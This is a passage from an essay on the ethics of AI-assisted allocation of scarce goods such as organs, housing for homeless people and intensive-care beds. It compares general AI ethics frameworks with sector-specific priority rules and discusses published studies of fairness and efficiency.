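| UNESCO | No rule required | Discriminatory criteria, social scoring | Judge each context | Impact assessments | For discrimination and bias |
| OECD | No rule required | Discriminatory criteria | No method | General risk management | People can challenge an output |
| WHO principles | No rule required | Discriminatory criteria | No method | Check for unequal effects on groups | Questioning and redress |
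| EU guidelines | No rule required | Discriminatory criteria | Explain and document trade-offs | Report harmful effects | Redress |
| EU AI Act | No rule required | Some kinds of social scoring | No method | Providers track performance, and public bodies assess affected groups in advance | Explanation and complaint |
| NIST | No rule required | Harmful bias | Left to each organisation | Measure bias and track impacts | Appeals |

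The frameworks do best on remedies. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's list, Australia and the United Kingdom made contestability a separate principle. But a person challenging a decision needs a standard to appeal to. Suppose a woman asks a city why its software ranked her ninetieth for a flat, and an official replies that the software worked as designed. If the city never stated who should come first, she can't show that the design was wrong. By contrast, a Black kidney patient could support a challenge with an old test result and a published threshold.

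The frameworks agree about which criteria to exclude in the easy cases. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the UNESCO principles includes the rule that AI "should not be used for social scoring", which would have prohibited much of what the Seattle dialysis committee did. Bans on discrimination help less with age, drinking or dependants, because people disagree about whether these are relevant at all.

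The EU guidelines come closest to a method for weighing claims. Under them, developers should identify conflicts, explain how they resolved them, and stop if no acceptable trade-off exists. The guidelines mainly address conflicts between principles, such as safety and privacy, but on a waiting list the conflict can fall within one principle, because two patients can both appeal to fairness.

The WHO's expert group does recognise allocation as a distinct use of AI. The ITU edition of its guidance discusses software that might help decide who receives intensive care or when to withdraw a ventilator, and warns that biased data could make such decisions unfair.

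### What the transplant profession wants

In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) present the position of the European Society for Organ Transplantation. They find that the many existing guidelines overlap heavily and mostly lack detail. They write that advice to secure distributive justice by avoiding bias "does not help identify the practical steps". They want guidance specific to transplantation that covers problems such as bias in allocation, the effect of AI on people's willingness to donate, and the shortage of data on ethnic minorities.

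That criticism is right, and it could go further, because even a model that treats every group alike can allocate organs to the wrong patients.

The society's working group included clinicians, ethicists, data scientists and patients, who discussed each statement until they agreed on it. Their paper is a starting point and supplies little of the guidance they call for. The group's main ethical recommendation is that clinicians should know the international guidelines, which the group itself finds too general.

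European medical-device and AI laws also do not specify whether a liver score should count five years of benefit or twenty. Kourounis and colleagues expect most transplant AI to be classed as both medical-device software and a high-risk system, so an independent assessor will usually have to check it before use. The assessor can examine data quality and whether staff can override the software.

The rules are also written for a "locked" model, which stays the same until its maker releases a new version. Regulators have not settled how to supervise a model that keeps learning. On a waiting list, such a model could move a patient down from one week to the next even though neither her condition nor the official policy had changed.

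### Primc's three steps

In September 2026, Primc, who also worked on the society's paper, proposed a method for producing more specific guidance, partly because so little work existed on the ethics of AI in transplant surgery. A review that began with 6,824 records found only 16 studies on the subject.

Researchers using this method first map where AI is used in transplantation. For each use, they record the task, the type of model and whether hospitals have adopted it. They record the task and the model separately because a simple equation and an opaque neural network can do the same job. They then set out who owes what to whom at the stage of transplantation where the system is used. Finally, they ask how the particular system's properties affect those duties.

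A model might predict whether patients will keep taking their medicines. A clinic, whose main duty is to the individual patient, could use the prediction to offer her extra support. An allocation body could use the same prediction to rank her below others, which raises a question of justice between patients. Primc's second step distinguishes these two uses, which a general principle such as "be fair" would not do.

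The method has limits. Primc divides transplantation into seven stages and treats only allocation as mainly a matter of distributive justice, placing listing among the patient-centred stages. But listing also rations organs. Britain's five-year survival test for liver patients can exclude someone with a 40% chance of surviving that long, even though a transplant might help them a great deal. The test makes sense only because somebody else could use the liver. Primc allows that a stage can involve both duties to the patient and duties of distributive justice, and listing should probably be treated as such a stage.

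Two people could also complete all three steps and still disagree about whether urgency should count for 25% or 60% of a score. The method helps identify the questions, but a body such as OPTN still has to answer them. Primc only sketches the analysis for allocation. A European task force began the full analysis in late 2025 and is still mapping the uses.

### Leaving the details to each sector

A defender of the general frameworks can reply that they were never meant to contain such rules. UNESCO describes its text as "a universal framework of values, principles and actions" to guide states as they write their own laws and policies. NIST likewise expects industries to adapt its method. Beauchamp and Childress did not decide how many points a lung patient should get for having donated a kidney, and readers don't fault their book for that.

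This is a good reason for UNESCO not to set the weights, but a general framework can require a rule without writing it. It could require anyone who uses AI to rank people for something scarce to publish who comes first and why, which facts are excluded, and how people can recover a place they lost by mistake. The same requirement would work equally well for kidneys, flats and school places.

Leaving the details to each sector works only if the sector has a body to settle them. Transplantation had national allocation bodies long before it had AI. Many other sectors have nothing similar, and AI developers lack the profession and settled norms that Mittelstadt thinks made principles work in medicine. Where no such body exists, whoever builds the software in practice sets the priority rule.

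### Local justice and housing

In 1992 the political theorist Jon Elster published *Local Justice*, a study of how institutions such as draft boards and transplant bodies distribute scarce goods and burdens. Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, argues that AI researchers should start from this work instead of importing measures of welfare from economics. Three of the rules Das discusses are already familiar from transplantation: helping the people who are worst off, as American homelessness services mostly do; choosing those who will be best off afterwards, as selective schools do; and treating those who will gain most, as battlefield medicine does.

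A local rule may not suit another setting, and a series of fair local decisions can add up to an unfair result. For example, if a man's poor health lowers his expected outcome, a transplant body, a housing office and a training scheme could each rank him low for a defensible reason. He would end up with nothing, and none of the three would see the whole pattern.

Housing for homeless people resembles organ allocation quite closely. As Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, most American agencies pool their housing places in a regional system. Los Angeles County had more than 75,000 homeless people in 2024 and about 28,600 permanent housing places, many of them already occupied. The county has used a questionnaire that scores vulnerability from 0 to 17. People scoring 8 or more got priority for supportive housing,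 which combines a home with services such as health care. Those scoring 4 to 7 were recommended for short-term help with rent, and those below 4 qualified only for other services.

Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, point out that nobody had based the weights or the cut-offs on evidence of what happens to people afterwards, or on how many places become free. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) reports that Black and white people received housing at equal rates, so an audit of selection rates would have found nothing wrong, but Black people returned to homelessness twice as often.

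### A price for each kind of housing

Tang and colleagues propose a different rule. A model estimates each person's chance of staying out of homelessness with each kind of help. The software then subtracts a "price" that reflects how scarce that help is, and puts the person in the queue where the result is highest. Each queue moves in order of arrival. The following numbers are invented:

| | No housing | Short-term rent help | Supportive housing |
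|---|---|---|---|
| Price in points | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| Rosa's chance of success | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Rosa's result | 40 | 42 | **50** |
| Sam's chance of success | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Sam's result | 65 | **72** | 55 |

Sam would also do best in supportive housing, but he would gain only five points more from it than from rent help. Rosa would gain 30 points. The rule is similar to transplant benefit, but it allocates several goods at once.

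The researchers used 63,764 assessments from 2015 to 2019. They built the policy on the first three years and tested it on the last two. Success meant that no shelter or street outreach team recorded the person again within two years.

| Policy | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| What Los Angeles did | 59.46% |
| Cut-offs on the vulnerability score | 59.80% |
| New policy | 62.53% |
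| New policy with priority for minority groups in allocation | 62.51% |
| New policy with perfect information | 63.45% |

The new policy would help about 500 more people leave homelessness each year. The policy in the fifth row also requires that minority groups be at least as likely as white people to get each kind of housing, which barely reduces the number of people helped. The most vulnerable people also tended to gain the most, so prioritizing need conflicted less with maximizing benefit in Los Angeles than it can in liver allocation.

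These are estimates, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a person in housing they never received. The definition of success is also generous, because someone who died or left the county would apparently count as a success if no local service recorded them again. The British liver score shows how much trouble a convenient target can cause, and a housing authority would need to fix this definition before using the policy.

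### Who loses from a better average

In their study of St Louis, *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) looked more closely at the households that lose out. They reassigned 10,043 households among four services, including emergency shelter and help to prevent homelessness, without adding any places. Their model predicted that 2,855 households would ask for help again within two years under the original assignments, compared with 2,611 under the best reassignment. The actual number under the original assignments was 2,765.

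However, 21% of households moved to a service that raised their predicted risk. They tended to be families who still had a home but might lose it. They had higher incomes than the households that benefited and more children (1.4 on average, compared with 0.5). Some of them lost prevention help and went to shelters instead, which made room for others. A count of repeat requests gives no extra weight to a child who has to live in a shelter.

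The researchers then forbade any reassignment that raised a household's predicted risk by more than five percentage points. Predicted returns rose only slightly, to 2,644, so most of the improvement remained. This limit is a useful safeguard, but it protects the old assignments as if people had a right to them. OPTN used a better baseline when it restored waiting time, because it went by where patients would have stood under a correct rule.

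Das and Fowler's co-author Amanda Kube later used the St Louis records to design priority rules for groups of households (Kube, 2023). Such rules are easier to publish and debate than thousands of separate predictions. Points-based policies can have the same advantage. *Designing Fair, Efficient, and Interpretable Policies for Prioritizing Homeless Youth* (Azizi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2018) presents one for young people on a housing waiting list.

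Predictions can also change the priority rule when people still make the decisions. In an experiment reported in *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) asked 458 online participants which of two households should get a place in longer-term housing. Participants who had already worked with predictions favoured the household with the better expected outcome by almost two to one, while those who had not tended to favour the more vulnerable household. The participants were not caseworkers, who might hold firmer views. Still, a housing office that starts showing forecasts to its staff may change who gets priority without having decided to. Kube (2022), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making*, concludes that such tools need to match the allocation's stated goals.

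Many developers do not distinguish between predicting risk and allocating resources. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) classified about a quarter of the algorithms it examined as tools for allocating resources, but it found that models built to predict risk often became allocation tools too, because their users gave priority to whoever had the highest risk. Those users were applying a sickest-first rule without arguing for it.

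### Intensive care

Hospitals sometimes have to ration intensive care within hours. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some jurisdictions used the SOFA score, which adds up how badly six organ systems are failing. Researchers have also built an AI version called DeepSOFA, according to ITU. Suppose three patients need the last ventilator:

| Patient | Chance of survival without it | Chance of survival with it | Gain |
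|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| F | 15% | 70% | 55 points |
| G | 1% | 10% | 9 points |

G is the sickest, E has the best prospects and F would gain the most. A severity score alone does not determine who should get priority. A hospital will tend to favour E if it prioritises low scores, and will favour G if it prioritises high ones. Das reports that emergency triage usually favours people in F's position.

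Das thinks societies accept this in a short emergency but dislike it on a permanent waiting list, where very sick people would feel abandoned. Persad and colleagues appear to disagree, since they think treating the sickest first makes sense only when a shortage is temporary. The two views are compatible once we consider whether the other patients can wait. If E and F could safely wait until tomorrow, when another ventilator arrives, the hospital should treat G today. If all three need a ventilator now, a quick end to the shortage does not help the two who go without.

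Triage also requires hospitals to decide in advance when, if ever, doctors will move a ventilator from one patient to another. Transplantation needs no such rule because surgeons do not take a liver back when a better candidate arrives. Long consultations and appeals are impossible during an emergency, so public debate has to come before it and a review of the decisions after it.

### When the borrowing works

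Das limits the discussion to goods that are scarce, that society controls, and that people have decided not to sell to the highest bidder. The transplant cases suggest four more specific conditions. The good should be indivisible, because otherwise everyone could have a share. Candidates should be on a common list, so that their places can be compared. A public body should set the rule and answer for it. And the outcome should be measurable, so that people can tell whether the rule works.

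| Use | Scarce and indivisible good | Common list | Public body in charge | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, survival |
| Housing for homeless people | Mostly | Within a region | Usually | Partly |
| Intensive care in an emergency | Yes | Within a hospital or region | Often | Yes, survival |
| Recruitment | Yes | One for each vacancy | Rarely | Partly |
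| Social media feed | Only the top places | No | No | Disputed |
| Advice from a chatbot | No | No | No | Depends on the user's goals |

Housing meets the conditions less fully than organs do. A flat is indivisible, but a housing office can spend the same money on a year's rent for one family or three months' rent for four families. So it has to decide what to offer before it can decide who comes first.

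Recruitment partly resembles organ allocation. A job can go to only one applicant, and employers could publish their criteria, compare results between groups and correct mistakes much as transplant bodies do. But an employer does not have to hire the applicant who needs the job most, so the procedures of organ allocation apply to recruitment better than its priorities do.

A social media feed resembles organ allocation much less closely. Writers compete for the top places, but the company ranks posts separately for each reader, and a post that is useful to one may be worthless to another. Ranking posts by need or waiting time would make little sense. Users might still want to know what the feed is designed to maximise, but they don't need a theory of rationing to ask for that information.

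Allocation rules are the wrong model for advice, and the ethics of bedside medicine is a better guide. A chatbot that explains dialysis well to one patient can do the same for the next, and giving the first patient a worse answer would not help anyone else. Computing power is limited, but a company can usually buy more of it.

### When there could be more to share

A ranking system takes the supply as given. This is reasonable for a surgeon with one liver, but less so for a government that decides how many caseworkers to employ. Public money ended the rationing of dialysis, which a fairer Seattle committee would not have done.

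*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares better prediction with greater capacity. In the paper's model, an office wants to find the worst-off people in a population but can examine only some of them, so it starts with those predicted to do worst. The next table applies the paper's formula to an office looking for the worst-off 20%.

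| | Share of people it can examine | Variation in outcomes the model explains | Share of the worst-off it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| More staff | 40% | 25% | 69% |
| Better model | 20% | 45% | 54% |

Doubling the number of people examined finds another 25% of the worst-off, while the better model finds another 11%. Hiring more staff would be the better investment unless it cost over 2.4 times as much as improving the model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Improving prediction mattered more when the existing model was almost useless or nearly perfect, but most systems now in use are in between.

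Their model assumes that examining the wrong person does no harm, which may be true of an interview at a job centre but is not true of a transplant. It also leaves open whether the help works. In St Louis, Kube and colleagues estimated that giving every household its best service, with no limit on places, would cut the rate of return to 25%, compared with 26% from reassigning the existing places. More of the same services would apparently have added little, although the study left out permanent supportive housing, the most intensive kind.

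Before a public body buys software to rank people more carefully, it should consider whether expanding the service would be better, though it won't always be. A city that publishes its priority rule for flats could also publish the cost of housing the next hundred families on the list. Residents could then question the size of the housing budget as well as the ranking.

Even the supply of organs depends partly on policy, since American hospitals leave thousands of recovered kidneys unused and many British families do not support donation. A transplant body that improved its allocation formula but ignored these losses would neglect patients whom no ranking can help.
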